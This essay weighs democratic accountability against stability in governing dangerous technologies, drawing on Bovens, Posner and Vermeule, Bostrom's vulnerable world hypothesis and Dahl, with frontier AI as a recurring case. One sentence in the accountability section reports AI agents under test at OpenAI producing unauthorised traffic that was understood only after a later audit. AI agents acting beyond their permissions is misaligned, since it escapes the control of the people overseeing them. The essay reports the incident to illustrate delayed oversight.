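# Trading democratic accountability for stability in governing powerful technologies

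## What accountability and stability mean here

Governments that control dangerous technologies often make decisions about them with fewer checks than democracy normally requires. They keep the facts secret, leave the choice to a president or an agency, or act before a legislature has voted. The public accepts this less accountable control in return for a promise of greater stability, in the form of safety, peace or order. Political theorists, lawyers and officials have argued about this exchange for decades, chiefly over nuclear weapons, emergency powers and surveillance. The argument now extends to frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. "Accountability" and "stability" need definitions here because people use both words loosely.

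Suppose a single company sells a new program that utilities buy to look for faults in their own networks. Scientists at the interior ministry find that it can also break into the control systems of most of the country's water plants. The minister can secretly order the company today to cut off every customer except those on a list the ministry draws up, or can put a bill before parliament. Passing the bill would take about four months, and anyone who followed the public debate would learn of the weakness, perhaps before the plants had repaired it.

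### Accountability and four ways of losing it

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition many later writers adopt. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. First, the actor has to tell the forum what it did and justify it. Next, the forum can ask questions, so the two can debate the actor's conduct. Finally, the forum can pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If the minister chooses the statute, the ministry has to publish its reasons, members of parliament can ask why a particular hospital is missing from the list, and they can vote the bill down or force the minister out.

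Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they may be as formal as a prosecution or as informal as a ruined reputation. He also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision. Transparency alone does not meet his definition. A ministry that posted its order online and then refused all questions would only have supplied information. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the decision records it recommends for AI companies: a record that can change nothing lets people see who decided but not do anything about it.

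*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the three parts to test existing arrangements. It rates the US regime for medical devices that use machine learning as strong. The Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can issue recalls. Sentencing software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending rates worse. Trade secrets block access to the information, and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction using the tool has to justify errors before any established body. These are one analyst's ratings, but the sentencing software is a plain statistical model that any trained reviewer could audit, so the gap is explained by the lack of such a body rather than by the software's complexity.

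*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) finds three reasons in the literature why accountability matters: it lets elected representatives control the government, it prevents or uncovers abuse of power, and it helps governments learn from their mistakes. Without that learning, a country that gives up accountability for stability can become less safe. If the ministry's secret list leaves out the utility most exposed to attack, for example, nobody outside the ministry can point that out. The paper also warns of overload, where reporting duties take up too much of officials' time, contradict one another or reward box-ticking. Some checks could therefore be removed without much loss.

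The sealed order would weaken accountability in four ways, and a measure can involve any one of them without the others.

One way to trade accountability for stability is to have fewer people decide, such as one minister instead of several hundred legislators. Bovens treats accountability as something that happens mostly after a decision, so having few decision-makers does not in itself breach it. But it does remove a forum that could have demanded reasons beforehand and blocked the decision. The extreme case is the authority to launch US nuclear weapons, which rests with the president alone.

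The ministry may disclose less, withholding its evidence, the list of favoured customers, or even the fact that it issued an order. A parliamentary committee with security clearance can examine secret evidence, but it cannot ask about an order it has never heard of. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let governments classify the content of a decision record but never its existence.

Review comes later or never. A judge who hears the company's complaint two years on will be ruling on a market that has since changed. Delay can do harm even when nobody is hiding anything. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents the company was testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that its wider significance became clear only with an audit in July, even though the engineers had full access to the systems.

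Finally, the decision may be impossible to reverse. If the order bankrupts the company, a later judgment in its favour restores very little. Bovens points out that officials who expect to be judged often adjust their conduct in advance, so later review can still restrain a minister who is considering an irreversible step. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude, however, that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can stop it before the point of no return.

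The four losses make one another worse. Secrecy delays review, and the longer a measure runs without review, the harder it is to undo. The number of people who made a decision is therefore a poor guide to how much accountability is lost overall. If one minister issues a secret order, but a court reviews it within a week and it expires after a month, less accountability may be lost than if a full parliament approves a permanent power that nobody reviews again.

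### Four things that "stability" can mean

The minister would probably defend the sealed order by saying that it protects stability. That could mean preventing a catastrophic attack or accident, in this case the poisoning of a city's water. It could mean avoiding war, if a neighbouring state might mistake an attack by criminals for one by the government. It could mean keeping domestic order, if people who learned of the weakness would buy up all the bottled water and fight in the queues. It could also mean keeping the government in power, if the minister knows that the ministry ignored a warning about the program a year ago and that the news would bring the government down.

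Only the first three benefit the whole public, including people who voted for the opposition. A government's survival in office cannot justify giving up accountability, because accountability exists partly to make it possible to remove a government from office.

So a government with this motive won't admit it openly, and will present its own survival as one of the other three aims. It can describe criticism as a threat to public order, a leak as help to the enemy, or a change of government as a weakness that foreign rivals would exploit. Any of these claims may be true in a given case, which makes the disguise effective. The sealed order would keep the water safe, but it would also hide the old warning and the papers that could show which aim came first.

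The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 raised a version of this worry. It sets up a voluntary scheme for government agencies to examine the most capable models before release, and lets those agencies help choose the outside partners who get early access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that such moves could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had by then labelled Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The two had also clashed in public over Anthropic's request that the military not use its model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. These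 events do not prove that the department applied the label because of the quarrel rather than for security, and someone independent would have to see its reasons to settle the question.

The legitimate senses of stability can also conflict. A state that secretly builds a powerful capability to head off an attack may frighten a rival into war. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) includes a similar conflict in its definition of stability, which comes mainly from central functions that prevent both catastrophic risks and destabilising concentrations of power. A central body strong enough to prevent catastrophic risks could itself be a destabilising concentration of power. But the paper's list of central functions includes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, so those who exercise central control could still have to answer to a forum.

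### Why accountability differs from liberty

Much of the older literature treats the problem as a conflict between liberty and security, sometimes as a frontier along which a society gives up some of one to get more of the other. How to balance the two is a related question, but answering it does not settle how much accountability to give up.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959) that "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" are logically separate questions. He defined negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. It concerns how far control reaches, whoever exercises it, so a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of negative liberty, perhaps more than some democracies would.

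Accountability concerns who governs, and even a harsh measure can be fully accountable. Suppose parliament holds open hearings and then bans the water-plant program for one year, with prison for anyone who keeps a copy and a right to challenge the ban in court. The ban heavily restricts people's freedom, but it meets every part of Bovens's account. Suppose instead that the minister phones the company and asks it, as a favour, to hold back one update for a week. This restricts hardly anyone's freedom, but the minister won't have to answer for it because no forum will ever hear of the call.

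The June 2026 order is closer to the telephone call than to the ban because it restricts companies only lightly. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that companies may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and that the text rules out any mandatory licence. However, the benchmark that determines which models the scheme covers is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the agencies have drawn the line sensibly. The order is still far from wholly unaccountable, since its text is public and any company may decline to take part. But the scheme being voluntary addresses concerns about liberty, not complaints about the secret benchmark.

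Berlin's other sense of liberty, the wish to be self-governing, is closer to accountability but not the same. In a 1962 summary of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he wrote that people who hold this ideal may not mind how much control there is if those in charge sympathize with them or understand their interests. He said the Soviet Union seemed to take this view. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires more than sympathy, because the forum must be able to question those in charge and impose consequences on them.

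In the same summary, Berlin accepted that security and peace can be adequate reasons for limiting freedom, but he insisted that limiting freedom is not a kind of freedom. Similarly, a government that trades accountability for safety may have chosen well, but it should not describe the result as another kind of accountability.

### What the alternative to state control is

When the minister has to choose, the alternative to secret control by the state is control by a private firm, because for the first four months there is no statute and the company decides who may buy the program. Critics of the sealed order will compare it with the statute, which is not yet an option at that point.

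Frontier AI is in much the same position. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Some of these firms have asked for public input. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises disperse much power, because the company still chooses the questions and decides which recommendations are feasible. In Bovens's terms this is consultation, because people contribute before the decision and cannot impose consequences after it.

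Not all the companies defend the arrangement. On the day of the June order, OpenAI published a paper arguing that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* adds that the mandatory testing OpenAI asked for would also favour large, well-funded firms. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan disputes the assumption behind self-regulation, that American democracy cannot manage the risk. She argues that it managed railroads and nuclear energy, and that product liability and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. Her point implies that private control is less lawless than it may look, since courts are also a forum for accountability, and that a government that claims it must choose between secrecy and a free-for-all may be overlooking laws it already has.

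For most of the world's people, the likelier alternative is control by another state. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that a hundred countries were party to none of the seven most important international initiatives on AI, while only the members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, were party to all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the capabilities a producing state has most reason to restrict, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, are ones that defenders in allied countries will need to control themselves. A restriction could be fully accountable to voters in the producing country without being at all accountable to a hospital abroad that loses access.

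There may also be nobody in control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. Different parties in different countries hold the models, the computing power and the applications built on them.

These comparisons can make secret state control look better than it does beside an ideal parliament. People can also use them to excuse almost anything, since there is always a worse alternative. The fair comparison is with the best arrangement that people could have put in place in the time available. In the minister's case, that might be a sealed order issued today, with a judge reading the file by Friday.

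### Three views and the facts that divide them

Some hold that trading accountability for stability is justified when the danger is grave enough and ordinary procedure is too slow or too open to meet it. Others reject the trade because they consider power that answers to no one dangerous or wrong in itself, whatever benefits it promises. A middle position is that a government may act first and explain later, but only within limits that a legislature set before the emergency began.

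Part of this disagreement is about values, and no evidence will remove it. A good deal of it turns on four questions of fact:

- Are speed and secrecy necessary? If the minister could have warned the water plants privately and still gone to parliament, the case for the sealed order is much weaker.
- Does repression follow, meaning the use of state power to punish or deter dissent or to violate basic rights? Those who would set limits in advance are betting that governments hand exceptional powers back.
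- Does less accountable control make people safer? If it does not, the public has given something up for nothing.
- Does AI resemble the earlier cases? States built nuclear weapons and kept them. Private firms build frontier models, sell access to the public, and in some cases give the weights away.

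## The case for accepting less accountable control

The best-known defences of trading accountability for stability come from two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Posner and Vermeule wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 about which branch of government should decide in an emergency. The stability they want is safety from catastrophic attack, which they call security. Bostrom wrote in 2019 about inventions that could let one state, or a few individuals, devastate civilisation. He is concerned with preventing both catastrophe and war.

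### The security-liberty frontier

After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration detained foreigners and American citizens as unlawful enemy combatants, proposed military tribunals to try them, and got Congress to widen police powers through the Patriot Act. Most legal scholars who wrote about these measures criticised the president for taking them, and Congress and the courts for going along with them. Posner and Vermeule (2007) disagreed and argued in *Terror in the Balance* that judges should not interfere.

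Posner and Vermeule's case combines two claims, which they explained in an *Online Symposium* (2007) about the book. The tradeoff thesis holds that rights are not absolute, and that legislatures, courts and officials routinely give up some liberty for other goods such as security. The deference thesis holds that the executive can respond to threats better than the other branches can, so Congress and the courts should defer to it more in an emergency than they normally would. Only the deference thesis is directly about accountability, since the tradeoff thesis concerns liberty.

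The tradeoff thesis is easiest to picture as a graph with security on one axis and liberty on the other. The frontier is the curve that joins the best combinations a government can reach. In *Security and Liberty*, Vermeule (2014) defines it as the points where neither security nor liberty can increase unless the other decreases. If a policy lies below the frontier, the government can improve both by changing the policy.

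Suppose the interior minister's sealed order also cuts off hospitals, whose engineers were using the program to repair their networks. Exempting the hospitals would restore a freedom and make the country safer, so the order is below the frontier. Once the minister has made every correction of this kind, the order is on the frontier, and each further customer let back in adds some risk to the water supply.

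Blackman (2011), in *Ben Franklin and Robert Jackson on Liberty, Security, and Social Cost*, points out that a government below the curve can also increase either liberty or security without changing the other. He quotes Posner and Vermeule conceding that the two sometimes support each other, since people without security cannot enjoy their liberty. Blackman also endorses the legal writer Benjamin Wittes's reading of Benjamin Franklin's remark that those who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. On this reading, the liberty Franklin refused to trade was effective self-government in the service of security. If Wittes is right, a line that people usually quote to defend individual freedom was closer to a defence of accountability, and Franklin thought that self-government made people safer.

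How much a society must sacrifice therefore depends on how near it already is to the frontier. Posner and Vermeule think American government is near it. According to a critical review from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, they believe the government has little or no "slack" left, meaning gains in security that would require no loss of liberty. They reason that a rational and well-functioning government would have made all such gains before the emergency began. When a threat appears, the frontier changes shape, and such a government adds security as long as the gain is worth more than the liberty lost.

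In a passage excerpted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they define such a government as one that makes no systematic errors of reasoning, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to increase security at the start. These are demanding conditions, and much of the later dispute is about whether real governments meet them.

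Vermeule's 2014 reply to his critics defends only the claim that there is a frontier at which more security requires less liberty. Some critics had objected that liberty is part of security, or security part of liberty, and others that many policies are not at the frontier. Vermeule answers that all of this is consistent with the tradeoff thesis, which he thinks everyone should accept. He is right against the critics he describes, though the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron and the lawyer David Cole have deeper objections. But the thesis is compatible with so many views that it settles little. It leaves open whether a government has reached the frontier and who should judge.

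### Why the executive should choose

Posner and Vermeule think the president should judge. Their earlier article, *Accommodating emergencies*, argues that in an emergency the states should give up power to the federal government, and Congress and the courts should give up power to the president. In their view, the government may curtail dissent that weakens the country's resolve, and people should put up with intrusive searches when there is danger at home. They acknowledge that a president may misuse this power for political gain, but accept that risk so that the executive can act quickly and decisively.

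Judges would still hear cases, but they would uphold any measure for which the government had a rational basis. In the excerpts that Opinio Juris published, Posner and Vermeule accept that this means judges "should almost always defer". They agree that the executive makes mistakes in emergencies, but deny that it makes more than at other times or that judges can reduce the number. They argue that a court with limited information and expertise cannot tell good measures from bad, so a court that strikes down some bad ones will strike down some good ones too, and losing a good measure during an emergency can lead to deaths.

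The minister's case supports the argument from expertise. A judge who reads the file by Friday will have only the ministry's account of what the program can do, and no scientists of her own to check it. She can approve the order, so that her review adds little, or overrule people who know more than she does. But she can see without understanding the program that a hospital has been left off the list for no stated reason, or that the order has no end date. The argument is strongest in technical disputes and weaker for the many abuses of power that involve no technical question.

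Posner and Vermeule would still hold the president accountable through a mixture of elections, limited public scrutiny and competition between politicians. In Bovens's terms, the executive would lose its legal forum but keep its political ones. However, voters and rival politicians can impose consequences only for what they know about, and emergency measures are often secret. Secrecy therefore weakens the checks that Posner and Vermeule leave in place, whereas a closed court can still examine a secret programme.

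They also argue that if a new danger appears and the president is the official best able to meet it, anyone who opposes giving the president more power must show that he had enough, or too much, before the danger arose. Vermeule (2008) offers a possible standard: a "rational legislature" that revises its estimate of a risk as the evidence warrants and delegates power to the executive accordingly. Very large powers may not be excessive by that standard, but a legislature can apply it only if someone provides the evidence.

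### Their answers on fear, minorities and ratchets

Critics of deference say that fear distorts judgement, because officials who panic, or give in to a panicked public, overrate the benefits of security and underrate the loss of liberty. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also improve decisions by motivating people to overcome inertia. They add that no group of decision-makers, including judges, can be kept free of panic without unacceptable drawbacks. This is a good argument against expecting courts to stay calm while everyone else is frightened, but a weaker one against requiring officials to review a measure after a year, since that rule relies on fear fading with time and needs no unusually calm judge.

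Another objection is that voters may be rational but selfish, and support measures that protect the majority at the expense of an ethnic or political minority. Under American constitutional doctrine, courts look especially hard at laws that target such groups, and critics wanted judges to apply this doctrine to the response to the 2001 attacks. Posner and Vermeule (2006), in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, answer that democracy is no more likely to fail minorities in an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct such failures during an emergency.

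Their book adds that selfish majorities might just as well choose too much liberty. For instance, a majority that lives far from the water plants might vote against searches that would protect the minority living beside them. But the critics were worried about measures that burden people who can be singled out, such as foreign detainees, who have no vote at all. The opposite error is possible in theory, but the book's argument doesn't show that it occurs as often.

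The ratchet objection is that the executive gains power in each emergency and does not give all of it back. *Accommodating emergencies* replies that proponents of this theory do not explain what lets executive power rise but stops it from falling. They also have to assume that the people who consent to emergency measures fail to foresee that the measures will last. Posner and Vermeule think that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of the presidency better than a series of crises does, and they point out that individual rights have grown as well. Their book goes further and says that the history of American security policy contains no evidence of ratchets.

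Even a lasting change is not necessarily bad. Posner and Vermeule's *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, argues that upheaval can free a country from a political order that has stopped working. The worst case is the collapse of Weimar Germany after repeated use of emergency powers, but they consider it a poor guide. Weimar was a young and shaky democracy, and they think even judges who cared about civil liberties could have done nothing to stop another Hitler.

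These replies are in some tension with what they said in the 2007 symposium. They wrote then that the 2001 attacks had caused a permanent increase in executive power, or at least one that would last until conditions changed dramatically again. They predicted that surveillance, detention and coercive interrogation would continue indefinitely, even under a Democratic president with a Democratic Congress. They can say that this is not a ratchet, because the powers would last only as long as the danger. But outsiders can't tell whether a power persists because the threat does or because nobody will give it up, unless someone other than the executive assesses the threat, and the deference thesis discourages courts and legislators from doing so.

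In the same debate, *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (Opinio Juris, 2007) similarly objects that the tradeoff thesis assumes an executive that wants what is best for everyone and will restore liberty as readily as it restricts it. Whether presidents are like that is a factual question, and in its view the Bush administration was not and many earlier ones might not have been either. Posner and Vermeule reply that people have always distrusted presidents and that nobody has proposed a serious alternative to a dominant executive. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to abolish the presidency, but most critics want a smaller change, such as a court that asks the executive for its reasons.

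### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Posner and Vermeule gave technology as one cause of the permanent change, because it let terrorists reach the United States more easily and kill more people. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers what would follow if technology went much further in that direction.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm or bring mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

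That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve the most serious coordination problems between states. People's motives also vary widely, so many will act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

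Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which the world could be vulnerable. In one, which he calls "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes too easy. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, a few hundred people acting separately could destroy civilisation if each destroyed a city.

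The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ in that time that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from powerful states with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If the submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being struck first could have pushed either into war. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could be similar if the leading developer had to choose between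 launching its system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

A third possibility is "worse global warming", in which vast numbers of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful and the combined effect is devastating. Climate change would have been an example if the same emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. The final possibility is an accident, in which even well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology because they have misjudged it. Scientists expected the American bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

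### Why the usual remedies fall short

Bostrom accepts that familiar precautions help against many threats, but he argues that none of them is a general solution and uses the easy-nukes case to show why.

Secrecy fails because the people who need to keep the secret have to know what it is. Szilard has to explain the danger to give other physicists a reason to stop publishing, but explaining it spreads the knowledge he wants to contain. Suppose he persuades the American government to close university physics departments. The government cannot tell the public why, and the expelled students will keep guessing until one of them gets it right. Even if nobody in America talks, scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently.

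Restricting access works when an essential ingredient is scarce, which is one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the ingredients are glass, metal and batteries, restriction cannot work, because even a government that seized every battery it found could hardly remove metal from a modern economy.

Deterrence fails because of the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would cause mass destruction whatever happened to them afterwards. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

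Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut the risk of their devastating it by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of such people needed to devastate civilisation might be one, a hundred or many thousands. Halving their number prevents this only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

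Stopping invention altogether would prevent black balls, but Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Greater caution achieves little if less careful people soon acquire the same technology. He thinks the two remaining measures could stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities, though some vulnerabilities would require both.

Extremely effective preventive policing means that states can watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. To show how far this might go, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a deliberately Orwellian-sounding "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers that look for suspicious activity. Officers review whatever the software flags and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that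 if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 is a price at which the scheme would become affordable, not an estimate of its cost when he wrote. He thinks such a system might even pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

The other measure is strong global governance. Watching citizens does nothing to stop two governments that each have a reason to strike first. Bostrom concedes that stronger control at home may make wars worse, since modern states fought their bloodiest wars with efficient systems of tax, conscription and propaganda. A global authority that could ban a weapon everywhere and inspect for it would remove the problem. It could also force a state to monitor its population if that state refused. If one person with a germ could kill billions, a country that refused monitoring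 on grounds of privacy would endanger everybody else.

A surveillance system started only once the danger is obvious may come too late. A reliable one would take many years to build, while a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and keeping it largely switched off.

Even so, he does not conclude that governments should build it. He calls the argument a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that counts in favour of something but may be outweighed by others, and writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the difficulties of surveillance and global governance, and almost nothing about their possible harms, because he considers these already well known. He does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh the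 reasons against. Reports of his work have often left out this qualification. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell covered a talk he gave in April 2019 under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, and quoted his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

He also has only a narrow capacity in mind, the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. His argument does not support policing opinion. In his imagined system, both software and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse, so preventive policing need not be unaccountable.

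Accountability would come under pressure for other reasons. A government that cannot describe the danger without spreading it cannot explain its reasons to the people it answers to. Bostrom notes that opponents would call a government dangerously unaccountable if it kept justifying harsh measures with secret information. If the system has to exist before the danger is visible, the public must decide whether to approve it without seeing the danger it is meant to prevent. A world authority would also be further removed from the people it governs than a national government is. Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else, even if some of its means were illegitimate.

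### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Bostrom leaves out the costs, so he does not show when they would outweigh the benefits. Some invented figures make the comparison easier to follow, but none of them is an estimate of any real risk.

Suppose that without new controls there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for fifty years is then 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, which leaves a 39.5 per cent chance that it happens. Now suppose that strict, unaccountable control cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.4 per cent but creates a 0.3 per cent yearly risk that whoever runs it establishes a permanent tyranny. If we count only whichever disaster comes first, the combined risk is 0.7 per cent a year, or about 29.6 per cent over fifty years.

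| Invented figures | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, each year | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Permanent tyranny, each year | 0% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe within 50 years | 39.5% | 16.9% |
| Permanent tyranny within 50 years | 0% | 12.7% |
| Either within 50 years | 39.5% | 29.6% |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, control is the better choice here, even though it creates a new danger. It stops being better once the yearly risk of tyranny reaches 0.6 per cent, because the combined risk is then back at 1 per cent.

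The outcomes may not be equally bad. Most people would survive an event at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and they could rebuild, whereas the tyranny in this example is permanent by assumption. Someone who thinks the tyranny is twice as bad should double its 12.7 per cent. The total with control is then 42.3, against 39.5 without it, which makes control the worse choice. The two totals are equal when tyranny is about 1.8 times as bad as catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would consider it worse than tyranny. Counting tyranny as half as bad lowers the total with control to about 23.3, which makes the case for control much stronger.

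Doubt about the danger also matters, because a surveillance system can be abused whether or not there is a black ball to guard against. Suppose there is an even chance that the 1 per cent danger exists, and no danger otherwise. Without control, the fifty-year risk is half of 39.5 per cent, or about 19.7 per cent. With control, it is about 21.8 per cent, because the risk of tyranny remains even if the danger does not exist. So although the same figures favour control when the danger is certain to exist, someone who is only half convinced of it should reject control.

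The comparison so far is between unaccountable control and no control, but there are usually other options. Suppose independent oversight made control slightly less effective but much harder to abuse, with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent for catastrophe and 0.1 per cent for tyranny. The combined risk over fifty years would be about 26 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent for unaccountable control. With different figures, oversight could lead to more deaths than it prevented. A strong case for control therefore supports giving up accountability only if oversight would make the control markedly less effective.

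### Objections to Bostrom and the replies

The most common objection is that the risk of tyranny would be high. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on a system of cameras in every home that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law scrupulously for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful in the hands of people acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

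He replies that engineers might design the system to operate only when several independent bodies agree, and to let each official see only what a particular decision requires. He adds that starting a careful project in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, because people would not need to build a worse one in the middle of a crisis. Even if the risk did rise, he argues, protection from catastrophe might justify it.

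Requiring several bodies to agree would keep some accountability, since each could refuse. Bostrom says more study is needed of how likely such a system is to work in practice, and he concedes that others might copy the technology without the safeguards. His point about calm times depends on the careful system making the crisis system unnecessary, but officials in a crisis might take over what their predecessors had built.

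In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that surveillance could also fail to prevent catastrophe, because totalitarian rule helps to create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, control would reduce the risk of catastrophe less than it seems to in the figures above.

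A novel cannot show how large the effect is. Bostrom's reasoning about numbers also implies that the effect is limited, because if halving the apocalyptic residual changes the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should not change the risk by much more. A surveillance state might catch most of the enemies it made. The objection is stronger against a system that is oppressive but only moderately good at policing.

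Ćirković also proposes dealing with the danger earlier, by controlling which technologies people develop. Technologies grow out of one another in steps that engineers can describe, though Bostrom treats invention as largely a matter of chance. Researchers could therefore map the possible technologies, mark the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. Ćirković compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to someone who thinks of it as tens of thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together. He answers those who think the map too complex to draw by saying that experts have often called things impossible that soon became ordinary. One of his examples is Orville Wright, who said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But that example also counts against him, because a co-inventor of the aeroplane could not foresee where his own technology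 would lead.

Bostrom agrees with part of this. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks early, so that the defence arrives before the threat. He also thinks some choices are already clear, including not developing ways to enrich uranium with lasers. But he denies that this is enough when a threat lasts a long time and destruction remains easier than defence. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies rather than replacements.

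Other critics would rely on protective technology, such as cheap vaccines and better masks against an engineered disease. If such defences reached everyone in time, the disease would not devastate civilisation by default, so it would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. The disagreement is then about whether any technology will be too dangerous for any affordable defence to contain, which nobody can know in advance.

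Directing which technologies are developed would intrude on daily life far less than making everyone wear a camera, but it would not remove the problem of accountability. A list of the most dangerous inventions would help anyone who wanted to build them, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can increase them in this way. The people who held the list would therefore have good reason to keep it secret. They would also need the power to halt research, including in other countries, and a scientist whose project they stopped might never learn why.

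## The case against accepting it

Critics of trading democratic accountability for stability think no one is entitled to such power, and they doubt that those who hold it will use it well. The American political scientist Robert Dahl made both objections about nuclear weapons in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture at the Catholic University of Chile adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. The stability he had in mind was the avoidance of nuclear war.

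### Dahl on guardianship

Guardianship is rule by a qualified few who do not answer to the public. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and Dahl finds versions of it in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. Dahl grants that brutal and incompetent regimes have used it as an excuse, but he does not think this refutes it, since the same objection would also refute democratic ideas.

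Its defenders say that public issues have become too complex for ordinary citizens. They argue that good rulers need moral understanding, knowledge of how the world works, and virtue, by which Dahl means the ability and will to pursue the public good. Few citizens have time to acquire the technical knowledge, but a small trained group might meet all three requirements well enough. Dahl thinks nuclear weapons are probably the best case for this view, because few subjects are as complex and none could affect so many people.

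Dahl answers that the hardest nuclear decisions are moral. Someone has to decide whether a government may threaten a war it would be wrong to fight, which targets it may hit, whether it should fire back after its own cities have been destroyed, and when surrender would be better than continuing to fight. A career in weapons design or military planning does not qualify anyone to answer these questions, and Dahl suspects that it may dull the moral sense.

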